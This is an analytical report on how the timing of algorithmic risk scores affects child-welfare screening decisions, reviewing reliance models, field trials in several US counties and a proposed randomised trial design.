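Workers seem to show more skill in the first experiment, since they rejected far more of the reversed predictions than of the others. But Collins suspects an error in the published chart because he finds the disagreement with the other predictions too low to believe.

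### How much weight a score deserves

Suppose a screener reads a file and estimates a 30% chance of removal, while the tool's estimate is 60%. Both are right on average, but her estimates typically miss by 20 percentage points and the tool's by 10 (these are standard deviations). Their errors are unrelated. If she gives the tool's estimate a weight of *w*, her final estimate is 30 + *w* × (60 − 30), and its expected squared error is:

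expected squared error = (1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²

The best weight is the screener's squared error as a share of the two squared errors added together:

best weight = 20² ÷ (20² + 10²) = 0.8

The screener will therefore be most accurate if she moves 80% of the way to the tool's estimate and finishes at 54%. Moving less would make her less accurate on average, even though someone who saw only the 30% and the 54% might call this deference.

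If the tool is less accurate and typically misses by 30 points, the same formula gives a lower best weight, about 0.31, so she should finish at about 39%.

| Weight on the tool's estimate | Squared error if the tool misses by 10 points | Squared error if the tool misses by 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring it) | 400 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 160 | 288 |
| 0.9 | 85 | 733 |
| Best weight | 80 (at 0.8) | 277 (at 0.31) |

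With the accurate tool, a weight of 0.9 is slightly too high but adds almost no error, while 0.4, typical of the experiments on advice, doubles the expected squared error. With the inaccurate tool, a weight of 0.4 is close to ideal, but 0.9 makes the screener much less accurate than if she had never seen the estimate.

If early display led screeners to give the score a weight of 0.9 and late display led to a weight of 0.4, early display would be better only if more than about 86% of the tool's estimates were of the accurate kind. The experiments give no reason to expect timing to make such a large difference, but a smaller one would involve the same trade-off.

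A screener who can tell the two kinds of estimate apart, and weights each accordingly, does better than one who gives every estimate the same weight. Suppose half the tool's estimates are of each kind. Always using a weight of 0.9 gives an average squared error of 409, which is worse than ignoring the tool, and always using 0.4 gives 224. Using the best weight for each kind gives 178. An agency could help screeners tell them apart by showing when a score is based on sparse or doubtful records.

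### When the screener's errors follow the tool's

The calculation assumes that the screener's errors are unrelated to the tool's. If she sees the score first, anchoring or automation bias could make her own estimate too high when the tool's is too high.

If *r* is the correlation between the two errors, the formula for the accurate tool gains a third term:

expected squared error = (1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10² + 2 × w × (1 − w) × r × 20 × 10

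At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the tool's estimate is 1, which gives a squared error of 100. The screener can then do no better than copy the tool, even if she has spent half an hour on the file. If she gave the tool a weight of 0.8 instead, the squared error would rise to 112.

A screener's agreement with the score is also less informative if the score influenced her. If she independently arrives at 55% and the tool gives 60%, each estimate is some reason to trust the other. Her 55% is weaker evidence if the 60% affected how she read the file. A supervisor who saw only the two numbers could not tell whether it had, and might mistake her estimate for independent confirmation of the score.

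However, independence is valuable only if the screener then uses the score well. With the accurate tool, an independent screener who gives the score a weight of 0.4 has a squared error of 160, compared with 100 if she copied it. Late display could therefore preserve her separate view but still produce worse estimates if she then dismissed the score. Independence matters more with the inaccurate tool, because a screener who copied its score would have a squared error of 900.

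An aid can also draw a screener's attention away from evidence that only she has. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Better Harness the Wisdom of the Crowd* summarises a study by Michael Freeman and Liang Xinyu in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with varying access to AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. When they had the AI's prediction, they remained active but engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the prediction.

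In child protection, the equivalent would be a screener who works as hard as before but pays less attention to what the caller said. Measuring how long she spends on a report would not reveal this change. The summary supports the concern about lost information, but it does not show that displaying the score later would solve the problem, because it does not describe a comparison of early and late advice.

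### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as following an AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition does not distinguish between misjudging how often the AI is right overall and failing to recognise the cases in which it is wrong. The definition also treats every error alike, whether the AI was slightly or much worse than the person's own judgement.

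Their framework treats the final decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's, and compares the person's results with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the result of always following the AI or always following the person, whichever does better. The benchmark is the result an ideal decision-maker would achieve with the case details, both answers, and full knowledge of how reliable each answer is in such a case.

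The person's level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which they choose the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues then calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if limited to that same level of reliance. This separates two losses:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best result at the person's level of reliance) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best result at the person's level of reliance − actual result) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

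Suppose a tool and a screener disagree about ten reports. The tool is right about six of them and the screener about four, so the baseline is six correct decisions. Suppose also that the files contain enough information to work out who is right each time, which makes the benchmark ten. Two screeners could both get six decisions right for different reasons:

| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
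| Times she follows the tool | 8 | 6 |
| Best possible result at that level of reliance | 8 right | 10 right |
| Actual result | 6 right | 6 right |
| Reliance loss | 0.5 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.5 | 1 |

Screener A follows the tool too often. She accepts eight of its answers when only six are right, so at least two of those she accepts must be wrong. Screener B follows it exactly as often as she should, but accepts two wrong answers and rejects two right ones. Screener B needs to know which of the tool's answers to doubt, and telling her to trust it less would not help with that.

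Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law school admission questions and found something like Screener B's problem. Participants relied on the AI more than was ideal, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had encouraged this. The reanalysis found that this excess reliance lowered participants' performance very little. Most of their loss in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

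They also reanalysed Fogliato and colleagues' 2021 experiment on predicting re-arrest, which had found no clear difference between showing the algorithm's prediction early and showing it late. People who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Judging first seems to have brought their overall reliance closer to the right level without helping them tell when the algorithm's prediction was better than their own.

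This complicates the case for late display, since its supporters hope that a screener with her own view will be better at spotting a bad score. The physicians in Yin and colleagues' experiment did get better at this when they judged first, but they could examine the AI's reasoning, while the people predicting re-arrest saw only a prediction. Noti and Chen also found that people who received a prediction after every first judgement often failed to identify the cases where it would have helped them most. Screeners may need to see the reasons for a late score before they can use their first judgement to evaluate it.

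The reanalysis also has weaknesses. The framework requires the answer each person would give without the score, which is missing when the score is shown at the start. Researchers have to substitute an estimate, and errors in it could create or hide a difference between the timings. Guo and colleagues also chart the two losses without stating their sizes, so it is hard to judge how much changing the timing would matter.

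The benchmark is also difficult to estimate. When almost every case is unique, the main method in effect tells the ideal decision-maker the outcome, which makes the benchmark too high and can exaggerate the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a second method that grouped similar cases, which makes this problem less worrying. But their framework only covers choices between two answers, so it cannot assess a screener who starts at 20%, sees a score of 40% and settles on 25%.

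### How early advice changed a team's reasoning

Most of this research concerns individuals, but a RED team has to agree on a decision. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments on teams making predictions. In the first, some teams received an algorithm's advice earlier, some later, and some not at all. Teams adopted early advice more readily and made better decisions as a result.

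However, early advice also reduced the effort that teams put into working out together how the facts were connected to the outcome. In a RED team, this might mean less discussion of whether a grandmother's daily visits make a child safer, or whether an old investigation is still relevant.

The second experiment repeated the comparison and also varied the quality of the algorithm. When the algorithm was poor, early advice harmed the teams' performance, because they relied on it more and had done less of the reasoning that might have exposed its mistakes. Similarly, in the worked example, a high weight is nearly ideal for an accurate tool but very harmful for an inaccurate one. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so we cannot tell how poor an algorithm would have to be before late advice became the better choice.

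The paper also argues that late advice helps teams develop expertise over the long term. This is plausible, because people who work out for themselves why a family is at risk may be better prepared for the next case. But a laboratory experiment is weak evidence about skills that develop over months. A RED team also changes its members every day, so any shared understanding would last only if individual caseworkers remembered it. Teams learn from discussion only if they reach sound conclusions, which is hard to ensure when they seldom find out what happened to the child.

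*Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a product-design experiment in which early access to the AI also helped teams. However, that AI supplied ideas for the team to choose between, which is very different from a score that points towards one of two decisions.

### When a score changes the cost of being wrong

A score can also change a screener's decision without changing what she believes about the family. If she closes a report with a high score and the child is later hurt, her supervisor may ask why she ignored the warning. She might investigate to avoid that conversation, even if she still thinks the child is probably safe.

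McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of this. Applied to screening, the model has two possible errors, a needless investigation and a missed child, each with a cost to the agency. A screener who shares the agency's view of those costs should investigate when the chance of harm is above this threshold:

threshold = cost of a needless investigation ÷ (cost of a needless investigation + cost of a missed child)

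If a needless investigation does 28 units of harm and a missed child 72, the threshold for investigating is 28 ÷ 100, or 28%. Now suppose that missing a child whose score was high also brings the screener blame, which she counts as another 40 units of harm. Her threshold for high-scoring reports falls to 28 ÷ 140, or 20%. With the same 24% estimate of a child's risk, she will close a report that has no high score and investigate one that does.

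A low score can have the opposite effect if it makes a screener feel worse about a needless investigation. McLaughlin and Spiess expect institutions to weaken this effect. Doctors, for example, are less likely to be sued for ordering an unnecessary test than for missing a disease. Similarly, a screener would have more to fear from closing a high-scoring report than from investigating a low-scoring one.

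McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, has the same effect as blame if people treat the recommended action as their point of comparison. Missing a child after overriding the tool would then feel like losing an outcome the screener could have had by following it. If losses count double, the weight she gives that error rises from 72 to 144, and her threshold falls to about 16%. An agency that promised never to punish an override might therefore reduce the effect without removing it.

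In the model, the extra penalty always makes people follow the recommendation more often and makes the agency's results worse or no better. It matters most when a screener is unsure, because fear of blame can then outweigh what she knows about the family. A screener who is sure that a child is safe expects no error, so she has no blame to fear. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none, for example when the penalty for overriding it is very high and the screener's own information is much better than the tool's.

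These results depend on the screener and the agency otherwise agreeing about how serious each of the two errors is. If screeners have been too willing to close dangerous reports, fear of overriding a high score could move their decisions closer to what the agency wants. Douglas County, whose staff had screened out many of the highest-scoring children, might have welcomed some of this pressure. But the pressure would apply to every high-scoring report, including those where the screener had good reason to disagree with the score.

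A tool can have this effect without making an explicit recommendation, because staff may read a high score as an instruction to investigate. In the model, adding a label such as "high risk" to a score staff can already see gives them no new information and can only distort their decisions. If staff see only a label, the agency should generally make less frequent use of the label they are afraid to override.

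McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest withholding some scores. In their model, these are the scores closest to the decision threshold, which help least in choosing between the two actions. This would be awkward in child protection. In Douglas County, even a score of 20 meant only a 35% chance of removal within two years, so with a threshold of 28% the county would have to hide some of its highest scores, the ones it most wanted staff to notice.

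The model is theoretical, and most of the experiments that McLaughlin and Spiess cite for it could also reflect ordinary anchoring. Alex Albright's research on bail supports it more directly. Albright isolated the effect of recommendations and found that they changed how judges weighed risks.

Showing the score last does not remove the fear of blame, because the screener still sees the score before her decision becomes final. It does make the effect of that fear easier to detect, provided she records a probability as well as a decision. Suppose she writes "24%, screen out", sees a score of 19, and changes only the decision, to "screen in". She has changed her decision without changing her estimate of the risk. An agency that recorded only decisions could mistake this for anchoring.

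## What child protection workers do with the score

Working screeners differ from most of the people in the timing experiments. They have often searched the family's records themselves, they learn in training what the score leaves out, and agency rules limit what they can do with some reports. For them, the timing of the score may matter less than what they already know, what policy requires and whether they find the score useful. If so, an agency could choose whichever timing suits its meetings and focus on training, rules and data quality.

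Field studies can test only part of this view. Researchers do not appear to have published a trial that randomised when working screeners saw a score. They have compared decisions made with correct and incorrect scores, and decisions made with and without access to a score. These comparisons can show that knowledge, policy or usefulness affects decisions, but only a study that also varied the timing could show whether any of them matters more than timing.

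### When Allegheny's software showed the wrong score

Until February 2019, a fault in Allegheny County's software sometimes gave the risk model a zero where the family's records held another value, so the score could leave out part of a family's history. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low and others too high. Screeners did not know about the fault. They saw the score partway through the process, after submitting the details of the report, and could still look up the correct records.

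The fault that showed staff wrong scores offered a rare natural experiment, because no agency could ethically have done this on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the score staff saw with the score the model later gave using corrected data. It excluded referrals on which staff had no discretion, leaving 11,802. The comparison let the researchers check whether decisions followed the displayed score or the corrected one, and how often staff overrode a mistaken high-risk flag.

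Staff responded to the tool. They screened in about 45% of referrals both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among referrals whose corrected score qualified for the flag.

Staff did not follow the score blindly. They screened in 66% of referrals that displayed the flag, but only 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They were even better at handling scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When the corrected score qualified for the flag, staff screened in about the same share regardless of the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

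The investigators' later decisions suggest that staff had good reason not to rely on these low scores. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators never saw the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

This result is hard to reconcile with strong automation bias, which should have led screeners to close more of the high-risk reports that displayed a falsely low score. But screeners who read the records and ignored the score would have produced the same pattern, so the result does not prove that they recognised the errors.

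The corrected scores are also an imperfect standard. Some differed from the displayed scores because information about the family had changed since the call, for example when the county identified a different adult as the alleged perpetrator. If an investigation uncovered facts that raised the corrected score, the displayed score would look too low partly because staff had decided to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to affect the scores less than the fault did.

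The mistaken flags may still have influenced staff. The screen-in rate of 57% is lower than 66%, but staff might have investigated even fewer of these families if no flag had appeared. Outside the highest range of scores, staff screened in referrals with scores that were too high about as often as referrals that correctly displayed the same scores.

The nine-year-old's family, with a stranger's jail record attached to the father, would be in this harder group. A screener can tell that a score is too low when she finds a history it does not seem to reflect, but she may have to doubt a record that looks genuine to tell that a score is too high. She may also prefer a needless investigation to the risk of missing a child in danger.

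Screeners corrected many wrong scores because they had other information, but this doesn't show that timing matters little. They had that information partly because most had searched the records before they ran the tool. A RED team that saw a mistaken 6 before opening the file might have searched less thoroughly and missed the history they needed to correct it.

### Newer and more experienced screeners

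De-Arteaga and colleagues also thought it mattered that the screeners had learned to make decisions without a score. If that experience protected them, staff who joined after the tool arrived might depend more on the score.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with 28,736 Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who each handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool's launch, with 16 junior screeners, who started after the launch and handled at least 300. Another 49 people, mostly temporary staff, handled the remaining quarter of the referrals. All of these workers saw the score partway through the process.

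Cheng and Chouldechova estimated that the chance of a screen-in rose with each extra point on the score by 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior screeners. These estimates account for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the increase adds up to about 15 percentage points for a senior screener and 21 for a junior one.

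Junior screeners were also generally less likely than senior screeners to investigate. At a score of 13, close to the average, they were about 6 percentage points less likely to screen in a similar report. At 20, the gap was about 4 points.

This fits the idea that junior screeners rely on the score slightly more, but other explanations are possible. Supervisors said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff, and that complexity might not appear in the data. The results for temporary staff also weaken the idea, since their decisions matched the score no more closely than those of senior screeners.

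Experience made no clear difference to how well staff handled wrong scores. On reports without the high-risk flag, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral whose score was too low than a similar referral for which the same score was correct. Junior screeners could apparently follow the score a little more closely in general and still notice a worrying history that the score didn't reflect. This suggests that access to the records helped staff catch wrong scores more than years of practice did, although Cheng and Chouldechova measured patterns in decisions, not whether the decisions were right.

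Cheng and Chouldechova's results also suggest that the quality of the score affects how closely screeners follow it. Among referrals concerning Black and white children, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a screen-in while the fault lasted, and 1.9 percentage points after the county fixed it. They describe no change in when the score appeared.

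A corrected score reflects more of what screeners find in the records, so their decisions would match it more often even if they never looked at it. The new model and low-risk protocol that the county introduced in late 2018 could also have raised alignment. The data cannot separate these causes, but they show how much alignment can change for reasons unrelated to when screeners see the score.

Once a report was flagged as high-risk, policy may have influenced the decision more than the exact score did. Among flagged reports, the displayed score no longer had a statistically significant association with the decision. But this group had only three possible scores and 1,494 referrals, so a modest association could have gone undetected.

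### Colorado teams that saw the score before deliberating

The best evidence that a score can help working screeners comes from a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. In the February 2026 version of *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report its results for 4,681 children whose families came to the county's attention between November 2020 and March 2022.

As in Douglas County, teams of caseworkers and supervisors met on weekday mornings. Someone read the caller's allegation aloud, and then one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score and read it to the others (mid-process display). The team then deliberated until they agreed. For households in the control group, the software withheld the score and the team continued as usual.

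A household stayed in the same group throughout the trial. If someone reported a child three times, the teams could see the score all three times or not at all. This made the comparison cleaner than in Douglas County, where a family reported again could switch groups.

Teams did not have to consult the tool, but their notes recorded a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available. They may have consulted it more often, because a team could look at the score and forget to write it down.

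Grimon and Mills measured children's wellbeing with hospital records, which are less directly affected by the county's decisions than its child welfare records are. They combined six measures, including urgent admissions, injuries and confirmed maltreatment, into a harm index. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.050 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children the county removed from home during the trial than for other children.

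Injury admissions fell by 21%, from an average of about 0.17 per child to 0.13. That result was less certain (p = 0.068), but the estimates for the other five measures also pointed towards less harm.

The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance but not the index that combined them, and an alternative way of counting hospital visits gave a p-value of 0.10. They also found a much larger reduction, of 60%, in the share of children with extreme levels of harm, but they had not registered that analysis in advance. However, some teams tried to look up a score while the tool was temporarily unavailable, and the children in those cases fared about as well as the control group. This supports the view that seeing the score made the difference.

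The teams did not achieve this by following the score mechanically. They screened in about 30% of referrals with or without it, and a high score made little difference to the chance of an investigation in either group. An evaluator who checked only whether decisions matched the score would have concluded that it had no effect.

Teams that could see the score chose different children to visit. The children they screened out had less harm afterwards, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those screened out by teams without the score. The teams with the score had apparently become better at recognising who did not need a visit. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited after a team had access to the score, compared with 6% in the control group.

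It can be sensible for screeners' decisions to vary little with the score, because the model did not take account of the current allegation. A family with a long history may receive a high score after a complaint that does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The agency had also investigated 30% of the children with the highest score in the year before their referral, and another visit to them might have added little.

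In their notes, teams with access to the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score prompted them to consider the allegation in light of the family's history, which may be how it helped. Word counts are only rough evidence of what people were thinking, but this is the effect supporters of early display hope for. Critics fear that teams will simply copy the score, but these teams did not.

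The score mainly helped when teams had trouble deciding, which supports the idea that its usefulness matters. When a team's notes contained signs of uncertainty, the score lowered the index of later harm by about 0.10 standard deviations. It made almost no difference when the notes contained none. The pattern was similar for referrals that took at least 15 minutes to discuss.

An earlier draft reported that access to the tool slightly weakened the relationship between the score and the decision. That result disappeared when Grimon and Mills removed 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings, where staff did not use the tool. Measures of alignment can therefore depend on who is in the sample, especially when the true effect is close to zero.

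The trial had no group that saw the score after making a provisional judgement. It is therefore good evidence that showing the score mid-process can work, but showing it later might have produced the same benefit, a larger one or none.

### Supervisors in Northampton County

Scores seem to have influenced decisions more directly in another trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026). The trial randomised access to a score across 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors used the score to help decide which cases needed closer scrutiny.

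Supervisors received the score together with the usual case records, so they may have looked at it at the start, or partway through if they read the records first. It is unclear from the paper's abstract which was more common.

With access to the score, the county gave services to more of the children at highest predicted risk and placed more of them in foster care. Decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Access also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it does not show whether these changes were larger or smaller than those in Colorado.

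Foster care can harm children as well as protect them, so more placements do not by themselves show that decisions improved. Fewer later reports are better evidence, but some of the fall could have occurred without any change in children's safety, because a child in foster care lives with different adults and meets different people who might report a concern.

In Colorado, by contrast, staff did not investigate more of the children with high scores. They were deciding in a short meeting whether a new report justified a visit, while Northampton's supervisors were allocating attention to cases. Staff may give a high score more weight when deciding how much help a family needs than when the law requires them to focus on a specific allegation. Other differences between the agencies could explain the contrast equally well.

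### Morning teams with a score and afternoon teams without one

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation restricted who could see the score. After the county introduced its tool in December 2021, teams that met in the morning could display the score, while teams that met in the afternoon could not. (Vaithianathan's research group builds such tools.)

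The afternoon teams did not see the score at all, so comparing them with the morning teams does not test early against late display. In the morning meetings, the supervisor who led the team had the score on a dashboard, but Haim and Vaithianathan do not specify whether the team looked at it before, during or after its discussion.

Their abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would estimate the effect of access in this way:

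effect of access = (morning rate after − morning rate before) − (afternoon rate after − afternoon rate before)

Subtracting the earlier rates is essential because morning and afternoon teams may always have made different decisions. But the county's timestamps were unreliable, and the data do not accurately identify which teams met in the morning before the tool was introduced. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that they therefore could not calculate a difference-in-differences estimate. Instead, they adjusted for the supervisor, the date and the features of each referral.

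Those adjustments may not be enough. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%. Without the rates from before the tool, these figures can't show whether access raised or lowered the morning rate. Suppose the afternoon rate had always been 37%. Access would have lowered the morning rate by 4 points if it had started at 52%, but raised it by 4 points if it had started at 44%.

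The paper also contradicts itself about low-risk reports. According to the abstract, access to the score reduced the rate at which teams screened them in, but a sentence in the results section attributes the overall effect to "increasing screening rates" for very-low-risk and low-risk reports.

The tables support the abstract. When teams used the score, the screen-in rate was about 9 percentage points lower for both low-risk and medium-risk referrals, after all adjustments. When the score was available, the rate was about 4 points lower for very-low-risk and low-risk referrals, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The sentence about increasing rates therefore appears to be a mistake.

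The analysis of whether supervisors consulted the score is weaker evidence than the analysis of whether it was available, because supervisors could choose when to consult it and may have done so in cases that differed from the rest. The analysis of availability avoids that problem but still depends on the uncertain comparison between morning and afternoon teams.

Adding the relevant estimates in the table gives a screen-in rate about 5 points higher for high-risk referrals when the score was available, and about 2 points higher for very-high-risk ones. This also complicates the abstract's claim that effects did not extend to higher-risk reports, though the table does not include a test of whether these combined figures differ from zero.

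The effects faded over time even as teams recorded using the score more often. Staff may have learned which kinds of families get high scores and begun to judge similarly without the score, as the participants in Noti and Chen's experiment seemed to do. Or they may have kept looking at the score but given it less thought. The model could also have become less accurate. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a record that someone opened the dashboard.

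The dashboard also colour-coded the risk categories, so Haim and Vaithianathan could compare referrals just below and just above each boundary. Just above the boundary between orange ("high") and red ("very high"), teams screened in more referrals and sent more to formal investigation, though the predicted risk was almost the same. Most other boundaries made no difference, but teams unexpectedly screened in fewer referrals just above the boundary between "very low" and "low". With four boundaries tested, some of these results could be due to chance, but the red label is a plausible example of presentation influencing decisions independently of timing.

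### Why differences between counties are not effects of timing

One might hope to learn about timing by lining up the counties according to when their staff saw the score.

| Setting | When the score appeared | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | Mid-process | Wrong and correct scores | Staff often looked past scores that were too low |
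| Allegheny County (Cheng and Chouldechova) | Mid-process | Senior, junior and temporary staff | Slightly closer alignment among junior staff |
| Colorado county in *Better Together?* | Mid-process | Access and no access | Less harm; no change in alignment |
| Northampton County (Baron and colleagues) | With the case records | Access and no access | More services and placements at the highest risk |
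| Western county (Haim and Vaithianathan) | During the meeting; exact point unclear | Morning and afternoon teams | Probably fewer screen-ins at low risk |
| Douglas County | End-of-process | Access and no access | Slightly more screen-ins at high risk |

Comparing different pairs of counties would lead to opposite conclusions about timing. Douglas County's teams saw the score last and became slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases, while the teams in the other Colorado trial saw it before deliberating and did not. If timing explained the difference, the score would have more influence when shown later. Northampton's supervisors saw the score with the case records, and their decisions about the highest-risk children changed. Comparing them with the Douglas County teams could suggest that the score has more influence when shown earlier.

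Even the two Colorado counties, which used similar tools and meetings, differed in ways that could matter more than timing. Douglas County had historically screened in at least twice as large a share of referrals as the other county, so its teams had fewer reports left to change from "screen out" to "screen in". Its teams could also face a review if they screened out a high-scoring referral, while workers in the other county faced no professional consequences for ignoring the tool.

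The trials also differed in what they could detect. In the other Colorado county, the researchers tracked children's hospital admissions and found a benefit they would have missed if they had looked only at decisions. According to Grimon and Mills, the Douglas County trial was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes, because of disruption from the pandemic and the way the county randomised its teams. We therefore can't conclude that showing the score late failed to protect children there.

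The scores also differed between counties. Allegheny's later model used the current allegation, while the Colorado models did not. Some displays included a chart of removal rates, and others included a coloured category or a default decision. The decisions ranged from a screener's recommendation after one telephone call to a supervisor's choice of which families needed closer attention.

Statistical adjustment cannot remove these differences when there are only a few counties and they differ in almost every feature. Researchers could learn more from many counties that used the same tool, rules and measures but showed the score at different times. Even then, each county would have chosen its own timing, often based on how it expected staff to behave. An agency worried that staff will rely too much on the score may show it last, warn them about its errors and tell them to trust their own judgement.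 If staff then ignore the score, any of these choices could be the cause.

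## How to test display timing in a randomised trial

A county could test whether timing matters by randomising when its teams see the score, while keeping the tool, training and review rules the same for everyone. The trial would suit a county like the two in Colorado, where teams meet each morning and can look at a score before they open the file.

### The four arms

| Arm | Order of steps |
|---|---|
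| Upfront | See the score, search the history and read the report, deliberate, decide |
| Mid-process | Search and read, see the score, deliberate, decide |
| End-of-process | Search and read, deliberate, record a provisional judgement, see the score, decide |
| Second look without a score | Search and read, deliberate, record a provisional judgement, review the case again, decide |

In every arm, the team ends by recording a decision and an estimated chance of removal. The provisional judgement consists of the same two items, and the display shows the tool's prediction as a percentage beside the score.

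The last two arms should look identical until the team saves its provisional judgement. A team that knows a score is coming may put less work into its first judgement than a team that knows it won't get one. The software should therefore assign the team to one of these two arms only after the judgement is saved. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), a plan for testing AI advice on accounting decisions, similarly proposes collecting every first estimate before assigning anyone to a condition. A timing trial can't do this for all its arms, because a team that sees the score at the start has no first estimate to collect.

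The experiment in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) is a partial precedent for the fourth arm. Participants recorded a first judgement and their confidence in it, and the AI then withheld its advice on two randomly chosen tasks. A county that did the same should tell teams that the software withholds scores at random, because they might otherwise take a missing score as a sign that the family has no records.

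### What each comparison isolates

Comparing the upfront and mid-process arms shows whether seeing the score early changes how a team searches and reads. Teams in both arms see the score when they deliberate, so the arms differ only in whether teams also see it while gathering the facts.

Comparing the mid-process and end-of-process arms shows what happens when a team has to write down its judgement before it sees the score. The comparison combines two changes, a later score and a written judgement, but a county would introduce them together. Comparing the upfront and end-of-process arms addresses the choice Douglas County faced.

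The fourth arm, in which teams reconsider each case without a score, is necessary because teams that see the score last also consider each case twice. Suppose teams in the end-of-process arm screen in 50% of high-scoring referrals at first and 58% after seeing the score. If teams in the fourth arm go from 50% to 53%, reconsidering accounts for 3 points of the 8-point rise and the score for the other 5. Green and Chen's experiment had no such arm, so it could not separate the two effects. If a second look alone improved decisions as much as a late score did, a county could get the same benefit without the tool.

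The first judgements in the last two arms also show what teams decide without a score. If teams take these judgements seriously, the trial doesn't need a separate group that works as usual.

### Referrals, households or team meetings

The county also has to choose what to randomise. If it randomises individual referrals, every team works in every arm, so differences between teams largely cancel out. But what a team learns from one referral can affect how it handles the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three ways this could happen. People might follow a tool more when they see its advice more often, less when it flags more cases than they can handle, and less after they have seen it make mistakes.

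Raji and Liu criticise a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a pretrial risk score only for even-numbered cases. Staff who notice a rule like that can predict which cases will have a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) used 1,891 cases from 274 hearing dates to test whether showing scores on one date affected the judge's decisions on the next. The test found no sign of such an effect, but it may have been too weak to detect one.

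Repeated use can distort the results in another way. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide the effect of an aid into two parts:

effect of constant use = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the aid's effect the first time someone uses it, and the habituation effect is how much that effect changes as they get used to it.

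Suppose a tool's recommendation is right 80% of the time, and seeing it makes screeners 10 percentage points more likely to follow it at first and 30 points more likely once they see it in every case. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, showing the recommendation in every case would eventually raise the share of correct decisions by 18 points. A trial that showed it in a random half of cases would find a rise of only 12 points, because screeners would be only half as used to it. Similarly, a screener who sees the score first in a quarter of her cases may never form the habits she would form if she always saw it first.

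Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of decisions. Some people would always have the aid, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it on staggered dates. This design can also measure what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect: how well people decide after losing the aid, compared with people who never had it. A version of this design could test the claim that late advice helps teams develop expertise.

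However, giving each decision-maker a single timing needs many people. In simulations of growing automation bias, this design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising decisions when habits had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when they had a weak one. Douglas County had about 40. Its staff also decide in teams, so teammates could not have different timings. A group of counties could randomise whole offices, but a single county would have to accept that its trial measures the effect of timing among staff who are used to both timings.

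Randomising households helps keep each family in the same group across referrals. In the other Colorado trial, 42% of the children appeared in a new referral before the trial ended. If such families can change groups, a later injury is hard to attribute to one display timing. *Better Together?* randomised mothers and gave children their mother's assignment to keep families in one group. But 61 children in the control group of its hospital sample still had the score available because their family structure changed.

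Randomising by household does not stop teams from carrying lessons between arms, because the same staff see families from every arm. The Colorado researchers checked for this and found that children without a score fared no worse on days when more of the other families had one, and that the effect of access showed no clear change during the trial. These checks are reassuring, but they concern access to a score, not habits of reading a file before or after seeing one.

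The third option is to randomise each team's morning meeting, much as Douglas County did. The team then follows one routine all morning, which is easier than switching routines between referrals. Staff can still carry lessons to the next day's team, and families can still change arms when someone reports them again.

A trial mainly about how timing affects decisions should probably randomise meetings, while one designed mainly to measure later harm should randomise households. On days when a team must judge first, the software can still assign each referral separately to either a score or a second look after the judgement. The team then can't tell these two arms apart until its judgement is on file, and comparing them within the same meeting is more precise. The county would need twice as many judge-first meetings, because each of these arms would get only half of their referrals.

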